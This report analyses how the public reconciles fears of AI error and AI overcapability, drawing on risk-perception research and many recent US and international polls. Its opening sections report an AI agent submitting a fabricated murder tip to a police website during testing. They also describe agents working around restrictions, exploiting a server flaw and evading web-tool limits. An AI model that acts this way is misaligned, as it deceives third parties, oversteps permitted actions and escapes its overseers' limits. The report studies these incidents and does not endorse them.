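# How the public reconciles fears of AI incompetence and AI overcapability

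## The two fears and how they could fit together

Surveys of public opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) repeatedly find two worries that seem to conflict. Many people say that AI makes too many mistakes to be trusted. Many also say that it may become too powerful for anyone to control, and some people say both. How people reconcile these worries matters because governments are deciding how strictly to regulate testing and safety by AI developers. Voters who see AI's mistakes as a sign of weakness may want different rules from voters who see them as a warning.

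One event can feed either worry. On the night of July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model built by the American company Anthropic, filled in a tip form about unsolved murders on a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself pointed out that there was no description.

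The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, ten weeks after the model sent it, and told the police department on October 7. This timeline angered the police. The model had instructions never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms.

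One reader could find this incident reassuring because the model made up a sighting and referred to a description that did not exist, and its message ended up in a spam folder. This reading takes an AI failure as a sign that AI is too weak to be a serious danger. Another reader could be alarmed that a commercial AI system sent false testimony to a police force without being asked, and that its makers took ten weeks to notice. On this alarming reading, the failure is a sign that AI is unsafe or out of its makers' control.

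The fear of incompetence is the worry that AI makes errors, gives false information, or is used where it does not work. The fear of overcapability is the worry that AI is or will become so capable that people cannot control it or compete with it. An office worker who expects AI to take her job and a person who expects AI to take over the world both have this second fear.

### Error, misuse and unintended action

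Which fear an AI failure reinforces depends partly on the kind of failure. A plain error is a wrong output, such as a chatbot misstating a drug dose or a screening program rejecting a loan applicant it should have accepted. Misuse is harm that a person does with AI's help, such as a scam call in a cloned voice. The system may work perfectly in such a case, so misuse gives people little reason to think AI is incompetent, and a convincing fake is, if anything, evidence that it is capable.

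AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own by browsing the web, filling in forms or running programs, can take unintended actions, meaning things that neither their makers nor their users meant them to do. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the company's recent cases into four groups: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on the model's web tool. Fortune reports that Anthropic calls most of this behavior "persistence", meaning that when the model cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping.

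Persistence takes some skill. An agent that gets into a server shows ability in doing something its makers didn't want, which could alarm people who would only be annoyed by a wrong answer. The Philadelphia tip contained a plain error, and its submission was an unintended action, but a person who hears about it may notice only one of these problems. Anthropic judged that the cases in its report had "minimal real-world impact" and ranked them well below the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July and September, which were among several AI incidents to make news in 2026.

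### Four ways to hold both fears

One fear may cancel the other. Someone who pictures machine ability as a single scale will take a blunder as evidence that AI is near the bottom and so poses no threat. Psychologists call a related reaction algorithm aversion, in which people lose more confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err than in a person who errs as badly. If the fears cancel, the people most worried about errors should be the least worried about control. News of an AI failure should make powerful AI seem less dangerous, and respondents should find it easy to say which of the two worries they have. The weakness of this explanation is that it assumes a single scale. A system can do many things and still do each of them unreliably, so a person can hold both fears without contradiction.

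The fears can also add up. A driver may worry about a car's bad brakes and about its powerful engine, and will worry most about a car that has both. This can work in two ways. A person may see errors and loss of control as separate harms. Knowing that she fears the first then doesn't help predict whether she fears the second, and news of a plain error affects only her fear of errors. Or she may reason that the damage depends on how often a system goes wrong multiplied by how much it controls. Each fear then makes the other worse, and a failure by a capable system should raise both. Either way, people who hold both fears should be the most supportive of regulation.

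People may instead give both answers because they distrust the companies that build AI. The Philadelphia police statement quoted by ABC News fits this explanation well: the department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and demanded stronger safeguards from Anthropic. That complaint was about the company's conduct and would apply whether the model was incompetent or highly capable. If this explanation is right, the two fears should rise and fall together, but the link should mostly disappear among people who trust the companies equally. The same respondents should also agree with complaints unrelated to ability, such as those about privacy. Their reaction to an incident should depend on how the company behaved, so prompt disclosure should calm them and concealment should not.

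The last way to reconcile the two fears is to attach them to different times, expecting errors now and power later. Someone who thinks this way will talk about mistakes when a pollster asks about today's chatbots and about control when asked about the next twenty years. If the question doesn't specify a time, each respondent picks one, and the results can look contradictory when they are not. A new failure might make this person think AI will take longer to become dangerous, but they would still believe that it will. Visible progress should ease their fear of incompetence and increase their fear of overcapability, an effect that follows less directly from the other accounts.

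People may mix these views, and different people may hold different ones, which makes averages hard to interpret. If the two fears offset each other for half the public and reinforce each other for the other half, a survey of the whole public could show no relation between them, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that they are unrelated.

### Accidents as signals

Researchers who study risk perception, meaning people's own judgments of how likely and how bad a harm is, have long asked why some failures frighten people and others do not. In his 1987 article *Perception of Risk*, the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed studies in which lay people rated many hazards on various qualities. The ratings varied mostly along two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is high when people feel they cannot control a hazard and think it could bring catastrophe. Unfamiliarity is high when a hazard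 is new, hard to observe, poorly understood or slow to show its effects. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted it strictly regulated, while unfamiliarity was less closely related to support for regulation. Experts' judgments of risk instead tracked expected deaths.

Slovic included loss of control in his description of dread, so overcapable AI should register as a dread risk for people who take it seriously. People who see a chatbot's wrong answers every week would rate them low on both dread and unfamiliarity.

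Slovic also argued that an accident matters partly as a sign of what may follow. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues, 1988) built on this idea of "signal value." A train wreck that kills many people can cause little wider disturbance because it happens in a familiar, well-understood system. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause great concern if people conclude that the risk is poorly understood, beyond control or badly managed, since worse could then follow. The paper's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which released too little radioactivity to be likely to kill anyone. It still led to stricter regulation, reduced the operation of reactors worldwide and increased public opposition to nuclear power.

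They also listed events and what people might conclude from each. If waste has moved off a hazardous site, people may conclude that "the risk managers are not in control." If regulators or company officials resign on grounds of conscience, people may conclude that managers are hiding the risk. The Philadelphia tip resembles the leaking waste, because something that began in a company's test ended up on a police server. In this scheme, people are alarmed by the managers' incompetence, which is easy to confuse with the machine's. A person who hears that an AI system blundered can conclude that the system is weak, which supports the reassuring reading, or that the people in charge of it are incompetent, which supports the alarming one.

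Most people learn about AI incidents from the news, and Kasperson and colleagues gave much of their attention to what happens to information about a risk before it reaches the public. They called the process social amplification, although it covers weakening as well as strengthening. Scientists, journalists, campaigners, public agencies and friends each pass on some signals and drop others. Four attributes of the information can raise concern: its volume, disputes over the facts, dramatization, and the symbols attached to it. On the evening of October 9, Fox Business ran the Philadelphia story by Sinkewicz (2026) under the headline *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip to police website*. About an hour later, the local station Fox 29 ran a report by Wilson (2026) headlined *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*. Both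 headlines are accurate, but readers who saw only the first would start out with a rather different idea of the event from those who saw only the second.

Direct experience can also either reassure or alarm people. Kasperson and colleagues noted that driving a car tends to reassure people about driving, while living through a tornado or a flood does the opposite. Daily use of a chatbot seems more like driving, which would favor the reassuring reading among regular users, but that is a guess that needs testing with experiments and polls. The framework can't settle the question because it allows for both outcomes and so can fit almost any reaction after the fact. Its creators called it "fledgling" and left open whether it would ever predict which risks the public amplifies and which it ignores.

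### What a poll can measure

Much of the evidence on the two fears comes from surveys. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, attributes the difficulties of such research mainly to whom researchers survey and what they ask.

A probability panel recruits its members by random sampling, usually of home addresses. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel* describes one with about 10,000 American adults. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, many of whom come through online advertisements or reward sites, and the pollster weights their answers so that the group resembles the population. YouGov, which often polls on AI, uses an opt-in panel. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* tested three samples of each type in 2021, with 29,937 respondents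 in all, against 28 facts known from government data. The average error was 2.6 percentage points for the probability panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. Among adults under 30, the opt-in error averaged 11.2 points. The opt-in samples did better on turnout in the 2020 election, which all three probability panels overstated by 8 or 9 points, probably because politically engaged people are more likely to join them. The study tested matters of fact, such as voting and health. No official record exists of how many people fear AI, so nobody can check an AI poll in the same way.

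Pew Research Center found that 8% of adults in the opt-in samples answered "Yes" to at least 10 of 16 unrelated yes-or-no questions, compared with 1% to 2% on the probability panels. Most of them were probably clicking through without reading. Such respondents will agree both that AI is too error-prone and that it is too powerful, which inflates the measured overlap between the two fears. Suppose 8% of a sample agree with everything, and half of the rest hold each fear, independently of the other. A true overlap of 25% then appears as 31%. If only a tenth of the genuine respondents hold each fear, a true overlap of 1% appears as 9%. Careless answers may therefore account for most of a small overlap in an opt-in poll, but they are much less likely to account for most of a large one.

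The format of the question also determines whether a survey can show people holding both fears. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American citizens to select every word that described their feelings about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious," 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical." Respondents can also report several fears when they rate each one separately. In another 2026 YouGov survey, which asked about technology in general, 84% were concerned about its effect on misinformation and 41% about a technology ending the human race. Android Central reported on an October 2025 poll for Yahoo in which 61% of 1,770 respondents thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Its headline said that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. Because both views were held by majorities of the same sample, more than a tenth of respondents must have held both. The two views are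 compatible, since AI that never surpasses human intelligence could still do enormous damage through misuse or error.

A forced-choice question makes respondents pick one of two or more positions. It shows priorities well, but it is a poor test of whether one fear excludes the other. Respondents who hold both can report only one, so the fears will look mutually exclusive in the results.

Poll answers also depend on how people interpret the word "concerned." In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were, if at all, that AI might bring about "the end of the human race on Earth," and 19% said very and 27% somewhat. Respondents could interpret this question in at least two ways. They could say how worried they are, given how likely they think the outcome is, or they could say how bad the outcome would be. On the second reading, "very concerned" is the natural answer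 even for someone who puts the chance near zero. Respondents also guess what the pollster wants to know and what their answer will convey about them. These effects probably raise the reported level of concern somewhat, though the poll doesn't measure by how much.

Asking about likelihood removes that ambiguity but doesn't show whether people treat the risk as a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% called human extinction from AI likely, while 6% placed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents called extinction likely but didn't place AI in their top two. That leaves only about 2% who did both, so most of the voters who prioritized AI seem to have been thinking of something other than extinction.

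Support for a policy is also distinct from fear of AI. A person can think a catastrophe unlikely and still want rules against it, just as people insure houses they do not expect to burn. Another may fear the catastrophe but oppose the rules because she trusts the government no more than the companies. Dreksler and colleagues found general support for regulating AI, but low to middling trust in either government or companies to do it well. Support for mandatory safety testing does not show which fear is behind it, since a supporter may expect chatbots to give bad medical advice or to slip out of human control.

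## What polls find when they ask about each fear

One of the longest-running poll questions about AI does not separate the two fears. Pew Research Center (2026) asks Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in November 2021 to 52% in the latest wave, conducted from June 22 to 28, 2026, with 3,488 adults from a probability panel. In that wave, 37% felt both equally and 9% were more excited.

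Almost all of the rise came within eight months. The figure was 38% in December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT's release, and 52% by early August 2023. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The 2021 questionnaire used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs," but the figure barely changed when the wording did, so the wording probably doesn't explain the increase.

The overall share of U.S. adults who are more concerned than excited about AI has stayed flat since 2023, but the trend differs by age. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that this share rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026 among adults under 30, and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. AI improved enormously over those three years, so if better AI mainly frightened people, or mainly reassured them, the overall share should have changed. Perhaps both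 happened and offset each other, but this question can't show whether they did, because someone annoyed by a chatbot's wrong answers and someone who expects machines to take over will both pick "more concerned."

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) asked about each worry separately in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts from August to October. They found the experts among authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, and the expert results are unweighted and represent only those who replied. Similar shares of the public (66%) and the experts (70%) were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions. More of the public than of the experts were highly concerned about job losses (56% against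 25%) and the loss of human connection (57% against 37%).

People who work on AI share the fear of incompetence, so it does not come from ignorance. But "inaccurate information" covers both a chatbot's mistakes and fakes that people make on purpose, which are misuse.

The experts also thought more highly of AI's abilities. For example, 51% of them but only 19% of the public told Pew Research Center that AI would do better than professional drivers at driving people around. So the group that rated AI as more capable was less worried about the jobs it might take. The experts' stake in AI may explain this more than their view of its abilities does, because they build the technology and 76% of them expected to benefit from it personally.

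The public's fears for particular jobs do not always match its view of what AI can do. Some 62% of the experts expected AI to reduce the number of truck drivers over 20 years, compared with 33% of the public. People who doubt that AI can drive have little reason to fear for drivers. But the public was more likely than the experts to expect job losses among musicians, even though only 14% of the public thought AI would write better songs than professionals do. An employer can replace a good worker with a worse machine if the machine is cheap enough, so people can fear for jobs without thinking AI would do them well.

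### Trust in AI's answers and abilities

How many Americans fear AI's incompetence depends heavily on the question. In the Economist/YouGov poll of February 13 to 16, 2026, 58% said they trusted AI in general not much or not at all, while 35% trusted it a fair amount or a great deal (YouGov, 2026). Six weeks later, YouGov asked 1,099 citizens how much they trusted AI to "provide accurate information," and only 45% said not much or not at all, while 47% trusted it. YouGov conducted both polls online, so much of the 13-point difference in distrust probably comes from the wording. Some people who say they distrust AI seem to be thinking of something other than its accuracy.

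The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which live interviewers telephoned 1,397 adults between March 19 and 23. They asked how much of the time people thought they could trust AI-generated information. The answers were almost all of the time (3%), most of the time (18%), only some of the time (49%) and hardly ever (27%). Quinnipiac's headline figure of 76% combines the last two. However, someone who answers "only some of the time" may have no fear of incompetence, just the sensible opinion that chatbots are often right and sometimes wrong. The 27% who said "hardly ever" are a safer count of people with a strong fear of incompetence.

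Asking people to rate AI against human workers measures more directly what they think it can do. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that Americans still think AI performs worse than people on every task asked about in both 2023 and 2026. AI's ratings have risen slightly, however, with the share saying it does worse falling by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. Most of those who changed moved to "about the same." Homework help was the only task on which more people now think AI does better (29%, up from 26%).

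People came to respect AI's abilities more but did not feel better about it. Over the same three years, the share saying AI does more harm than good went from 40% to 39%, after a dip to 31% in 2025. The share expecting it to reduce the number of American jobs within ten years rose from 75% to 79%. If people thought greater competence would resolve their worries, one would expect a clearer drop in the share who see more harm than good.

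YouGov asked about more tasks, and also about the future. Each respondent compared AI with professionals on 15 of 22 tasks. Translation ranked highest, with 47% saying AI is better than people, followed by creating software at 34%. For driving, 14% said AI is better and 54% said it is worse. The figures were 10% and 57% for judging court cases, and 10% and 58% for complex ethical decisions.

The pollsters then asked for the same ratings for "a decade from now." Respondents as a whole did not give very different answers, though people who reconcile the two fears by expecting errors now and power later should have done so. The share rating AI better than professionals rose most for diagnosing medical conditions, by nine points from 22% to 31%, and for driving, by eight points. It fell by two points for translation. None of the 22 tasks had a majority expecting AI to be better than professionals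 in ten years.

Yet 54% of the same sample thought that AI already is more intelligent than people or is likely to become so "eventually." Some respondents may have been thinking well beyond ten years ahead. Others may have a picture of superhuman AI, perhaps from films or headlines, that has no connection to how they think of it as a driver or a judge. However, most respondents to the Yahoo poll thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Since a majority will call either possibility likely when asked about it, there is reason to be cautious about treating such beliefs as fixed.

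### Distrust when AI is the more accurate reader

In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, interviewers asked people to suppose that "it were proven that an AI tool is more accurate than a human" at reading medical scans, a condition meant to remove accuracy as a concern. In that case, 81% would want to rely on both the AI and a human, 14% on a human alone, and 3% on the AI alone.

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac who worked on the survey, saw this as part of the lack of trust found throughout the poll. That interpretation goes too far for most of the 81%, because someone who cares only about accuracy could reasonably want both. Proof that AI is more accurate than a human does not show that it is more accurate than the two together. Suppose the AI misses 5 tumors in 100, the doctor misses 10, and their errors are independent. They will then both miss the same tumor only once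 in 200 cases. Using both does produce more false alarms to follow up, and the benefit disappears if the doctor overrules the AI when it is right.

The 14% would give up a reader they had just been told was more accurate, so their distrust can't rest on error rates unless they didn't believe the premise. The share was 20% in households earning under $50,000 and between 8% and 10% in richer ones, and it varied little by generation.

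Some of the 81% surely also want a human for reasons other than accuracy, such as having somebody to explain the result or answer for a mistake. Other polls suggest these reasons matter a good deal. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes an opt-in survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI alone decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% wanted no AI involved. For hiring, 34% would accept AI as an assistant that does not make the final decision.

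Similarly, YouGov's respondents trusted AI least on ethics. Some 64% had little or no trust in it to make ethical decisions, 19 points more than distrusted its accuracy. Only 3% trusted the military's AI systems more than its leaders to decide on deadly force, while 53% trusted the leaders more. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an Associated Press-NORC poll in which eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control.

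Some of this distrust does take errors into account. According to CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do*, Americans are comfortable with AI proofreading or searching online and less comfortable with it diagnosing illness, doing their taxes or driving their taxi. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* cites a similar gap in YouGov data: 15% trust AI in financial services and 48% have little or no trust in it, while trust and distrust are evenly balanced for leisure and entertainment. People who think AI errs equally often in both areas should still be warier of it in finance, because a mistake in a pension can ruin a retirement, while a bad film recommendation wastes an evening.

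Either fear can make people want a human in charge, which makes the two hard to separate. A person may want a doctor to check an AI's reading of a scan because AI makes mistakes, or because she does not want machines deciding what happens to people, however good they are. When 80% of YouGov's respondents said they were concerned about "a decline of human oversight in decision-making," some must have been thinking of bad decisions and others of lost control, and many probably did not distinguish between the two.

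### Survival, jobs and people with bad intentions

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30 under the same title as the March poll, found widespread fear of overcapability. 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. A quarter were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

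The wording sets a low bar, because people can believe an AI system "could potentially" threaten survival without thinking it likely. YouGov asked a stricter question in the spring, about AI causing the end of the human race, and 45% were concerned. Only about a quarter of the voters in Jain's poll called that outcome likely. Quinnipiac also polled after a run of public warnings about rogue AI agents, so the timing may account for part of the gap. The 73% shows that most Americans don't dismiss the idea, but not that most expect it to happen.

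The same September interviewers asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Humans were the greater concern for 52% and autonomous agents for 33%, while 12% offered no opinion and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm. The same sample answered the survival question, and even if everyone who chose autonomous agents was also concerned about survival, people who did not name agents as the bigger worry would still make up 40 of the 73 points, more than half of those concerned. Many of them may be thinking of a terrorist or a government with a powerful tool, in which case they think AI is capable but worry about who controls it.

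The 52% may fear autonomous agents too, since the question made them choose one fear. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. That September poll appeared within two weeks of Quinnipiac's. A majority fears AI acting alone when pollsters ask about it separately, but a third picks it when they have to choose between that and human malice.

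Fear of being unable to compete with AI is more widespread and much more ordinary. In Pew Research Center's June survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer American jobs over 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, 70% expected fewer job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. People mostly fear for others' jobs, though. Only 30% of employed respondents were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete.

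Many Americans also think AI is moving too fast. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 adults on Pew's probability panel, in which 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. The Associated Press-NORC figure in October was 64% for too quickly. People may hold this view because they fear overcapability or because companies release products that don't work yet.

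### Whether the same people hold both fears

Two majorities in one sample must overlap. If 58% of a group hold one view and 73% hold another, at least 31% must hold both, because the two shares add up to 131%. The smallest possible overlap is the sum of the two shares minus 100%, or zero if that is negative. The largest possible overlap is the smaller of the two shares, here 58%.

Those two numbers are the February figure for distrust of AI and the September figure for concern about survival. They come from different pollsters, samples and months, so the 31% is only an illustration. But several polls asked one sample about both kinds of worry, and for those the same rule gives real limits on the overlap. The table also shows what the overlap would be if the fears were independent, meaning that people who held one were no more or less likely to hold the other.

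| Poll | Worry about errors | Worry about capability | Smallest overlap | If independent | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues, August 2024 | Highly concerned about inaccurate information: 66% | Highly concerned about job loss: 56% | 22% | 37% | 56% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | Trust AI information some of the time or hardly ever: 76% | Expect fewer jobs: 70% | 46% | 53% | 70% |
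| YouGov, March–April 2026 | Little or no trust in AI's accuracy: 45% | Concerned about the end of the human race: 45% | 0% | 20% | 45% |

The Quinnipiac row shows that one fear does not always cancel the other, at least if expecting AI to take jobs counts as fear of overcapability. The minimum share of Americans who both doubt AI's information and expect it to shrink the job market is close to half, give or take a few points of sampling error. This result depends on treating trust "only some of the time" as distrust. The 27% who answered "hardly ever" and the 70% who expect fewer jobs need not overlap at all. McClain and colleagues provide a smaller minimum, but it is more reliable because everyone counted was extremely or very concerned about both things and careless answers are rare on a probability panel.

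YouGov's published totals don't show how many people in its sample both distrusted AI's accuracy and worried about human extinction. The two groups could have had no members in common or been identical. If the overlap were well below 20%, people with one fear would tend not to have the other, while a figure well above 20% would mean that something linked the two fears, perhaps a belief that powerful and unreliable systems are the worst kind, or a general distrust of the industry. A pollster with the individual answers could easily calculate the overlap, and Jain published a similar joint figure for extinction and voting priorities. Cross-tabulations of the two fears are much harder to find than breakdowns by age and party.

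Those breakdowns offer indirect and mixed evidence. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, among people who said they knew "hardly anything" about AI, 44% hardly ever trusted its information and 31% were very concerned about it, compared with 25% and 50% of those who said they knew "a great deal." Each group probably had only 200 to 270 people, but gaps of 19 points are too large for sampling error alone to explain. The pattern by age was similar. The oldest generation, born from 1928 to 1945, was the most likely to trust AI only some of the time or less (90%, against 72% in Generation Z) and the least likely to expect job losses (57%, against 81%).

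This is roughly what one would expect if people who think little of AI fear it less. But the differences by gender and party don't fit that explanation. Women were more likely than men both to doubt AI's information (79% against 73%) and to expect fewer jobs (74% against 65%). Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to doubt the information (77% and 79%), but Democrats were far more likely to be very concerned about AI (49% against 28%).

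Comparisons between groups can also mislead about individuals. Many of the oldest respondents have retired and rarely use chatbots. Retirement could affect their answer about one fear, and rarely using chatbots could affect their answer about the other, without the two fears having any effect on each other. Individual answers would be imprecise too. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a probability panel whose members answered the same question about AI's effect on the country twice, about four months apart, with a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect match. If answers to one question vary that much, a poll will understate the connection between answers to two different questions.

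The polls give some support to the idea that distrust of the people behind AI drives both fears. In September, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. At least 47% of the sample must therefore have both that distrust and concern about human survival. Rutgers surveys on confidence in AI to act in the public interest provide better evidence. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had such confidence. By the summer of 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did. Both parties were judging the same technology, so changes in what AI can do can hardly explain why they moved in opposite directions. A new presidential administration took office between the surveys, and a change in who seems to support AI is the more natural explanation.

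People also do not seem to place AI on a single scale from weak to strong. Most seem able to believe both that it will help medical research and that it will make online information less accurate. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey of 1,330 adults, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research over ten years and 16% expected a negative one. In the summer wave, which included 93% of the same people, 51% expected AI to damage the accuracy of news and information online.

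### Users and non-users

If familiarity with AI reduces fear, regular users should be less afraid of it. This held on the broadest question in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey of 1,320 adults. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected its effect on the United States to be negative, compared with 29% of heavy users, who had used it many times or almost every day.

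On particular harms it mostly fails.

| Share expecting a negative effect over ten years | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Accuracy of news and information online | 57% | 50% | 49% |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Personal privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy users of AI are much more likely than non-users to expect benefits from it, but hardly less likely to see dangers. In the spring wave, 72% of heavy users expected a positive effect on medical research, compared with 31% of non-users. In the summer wave, 44% expected one on education, compared with 14%. The Rutgers survey also found little difference in worry, with 48% of daily users and half of all adults describing themselves as worried about AI.

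These comparisons can't show that use changes anyone's mind, because people choose whether to use AI. Among adults who never use chatbots, 79% told Pew Research Center that concern about how their personal information would be used was a major or minor reason. Distrust of accuracy was another common reason. People who have doubts stay away, so users would look less worried even if using a chatbot reassured nobody. Trends over time avoid part of this problem, and they suggest that chatbot use does little to reassure people. Gottfried and colleagues report that the share of adults using chatbots grew from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, though the question changed slightly. The share more concerned than excited was 51% in 2024 and 52% in 2026.

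Using AI also doesn't seem to teach people much about how it works. Rutgers asked respondents to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Daily users got 49% right and the public as a whole got 48%, about the same as random guessing, although 82% of daily users said they understood the basics. People may learn from experience that a chatbot is useful for writing letters and unreliable on dates, but this is little help in judging whether its makers can control a more powerful one.

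### Other countries

Americans are among the more worried publics. *'Anglosphere' most nervous about rise of AI, global survey finds* (Booth, 2025) describes an Ipsos poll of 23,000 adults in 30 countries. People in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia were more nervous about AI, and less excited, than people in the European Union's largest economies. Dreksler and colleagues likewise found that people in China and India are often more positive than Americans and Britons.

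Worry may be lower in Europe partly because many people have no opinion yet. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports that 45% of people in Hungary and Italy are neutral or don't know what to think about AI's merits, as are 44% in France, 43% in Poland and 41% in Germany. Undecided people could move toward either fear after a large incident makes the news.

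In the Ipsos data, nervousness about AI also varied with how far people trusted their government to regulate it. That fits with American opinion, since Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively. The Ipsos pattern suggests that national differences have less to do with how good people think the technology is than with whether they expect anyone to control it. The evidence is only a correlation across countries that differ in income, media and much else. These surveys also measured general nervousness or optimism, so they can't show whether a French or an Indian respondent who worries about AI's mistakes also worries about its power.

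## What people say in their own words about how AI goes wrong

Unlike closed questions, open questions let people name fears that the pollster didn't list. Their answers also help show what they mean by words such as "unsafe" and "control," which polls usually leave undefined.

### Why people call AI unsafe

In online surveys between April and August 2025, the American polling company Civiqs asked about AI's usefulness and safety separately (*Public Perceptions of AI*, 2025). Half of Americans did not trust AI to be helpful and 65% did not trust it to be safe, so at least 15% distrusted its safety but not its helpfulness.

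Civiqs also asked, "In what ways do you think Artificial Intelligence is unsafe?" and sorted 4,565 typed answers into 11 categories. The largest was misinformation, mistakes and false output (21%), followed by malicious use (14%) and lack of control and regulation (12%). Another 9% wrote mainly about lost jobs and economic disruption, and 8% about AI becoming autonomous, often citing the film *Terminator*.

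The answers in the "unsafe because inaccurate" category show that many people consider errors dangerous, which is hard to reconcile with the reassuring reading. But most of the answers that Civiqs quotes in this category describe a danger that doesn't depend on AI being powerful. One person wrote that AI "has given me incorrect information on several occasions." Another worried that bad advice would lead people to make poor decisions. This is still a fear of incompetence, because the harm comes from a person believing a machine that is wrong. People seem to use "unsafe" both for this fear and for the fear of powerful AI, but that doesn't show that they connect the two.

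Civiqs also coded the answers in a way that prevents a firmer conclusion. It placed each person in one category, according to the concern they expressed most strongly, so someone who wrote about both false information and runaway AI was counted under only one of them. Like a forced choice, this hides overlap. The largest category also mixes AI's own errors with false information that people spread on purpose.

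"Control" is ambiguous too. The answers Civiqs quotes under lack of control and regulation mention companies chasing profit, missing safeguards and the question of who monitors the programmers. These people think companies and governments are failing to control AI, which is different from thinking nobody could. If only the categories for jobs and autonomous AI count as fear of overcapability, that fear accounts for 17% of the answers, slightly less than mistakes and misinformation.

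A few Civiqs respondents explained how their worries fit together. One wrote that AI is "not sufficiently developed to be a problem" but may become autonomous in 10 to 15 years. Another was not scared of AI itself but was very scared of capitalists who want to replace workers with it. Civiqs chose these responses as illustrations, so they don't show how common these views are.

### Fakes, mistakes and dependence

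Pew Research Center asked a similar open question on its probability panel. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 57% of 5,023 American adults rated AI's risks to society as high or very high in June 2025. Pew asked 1,515 of these people for their main reason and could count one answer under several headings.

Answers about accuracy (18%) and human control of AI (17%) were almost equally common. However, detailed results from Pew Research Center (2025) show that few of the accuracy answers were about AI's own mistakes.

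| Concern | Civiqs: how AI is unsafe | Pew: why AI's risks are high |
|---|---|---|
| AI's own mistakes | 21%, together with misinformation | 3% |
| Misinformation | Counted with mistakes | 6% |
| Deepfakes, or difficulty telling what is real | 8% | 11% |
| Use by criminals and other bad actors | 14% | 11% |
| AI taking over or becoming autonomous | 8% | 9% |
| Lack of control | 12%, together with regulation | 8% |
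| Dependence, laziness or weaker thinking | 11% | 22% |
| Job loss | 9%, together with other economic harm | 9% |

Most of the people who mentioned accuracy to Pew were worried about fakes and misinformation. So when 66% of the public said in the 2024 survey that they were highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI, many were probably thinking of deepfakes, and the figure likely overstates the fear of AI incompetence.

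The gap between 3% and 21% has several likely causes. Civiqs combined mistakes with misinformation, which accounts for some of it. Pew asked about risks "for society," and people may see a chatbot's wrong answer as more of a problem for the person who receives it. Another 6% of Pew's respondents said AI was unproven and that they didn't trust it, and some of them may have been thinking of errors. A further 16% gave no answer.

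Dependence on AI was the most common specific reason in Pew's results, and it doesn't fit well with either the fear of incompetence or the fear of overcapability. People can become lazy by handing their thinking over to AI only if it works well enough, or seems to. The worry that people will lose abilities would remain even if AI made no errors and stayed under perfect control.

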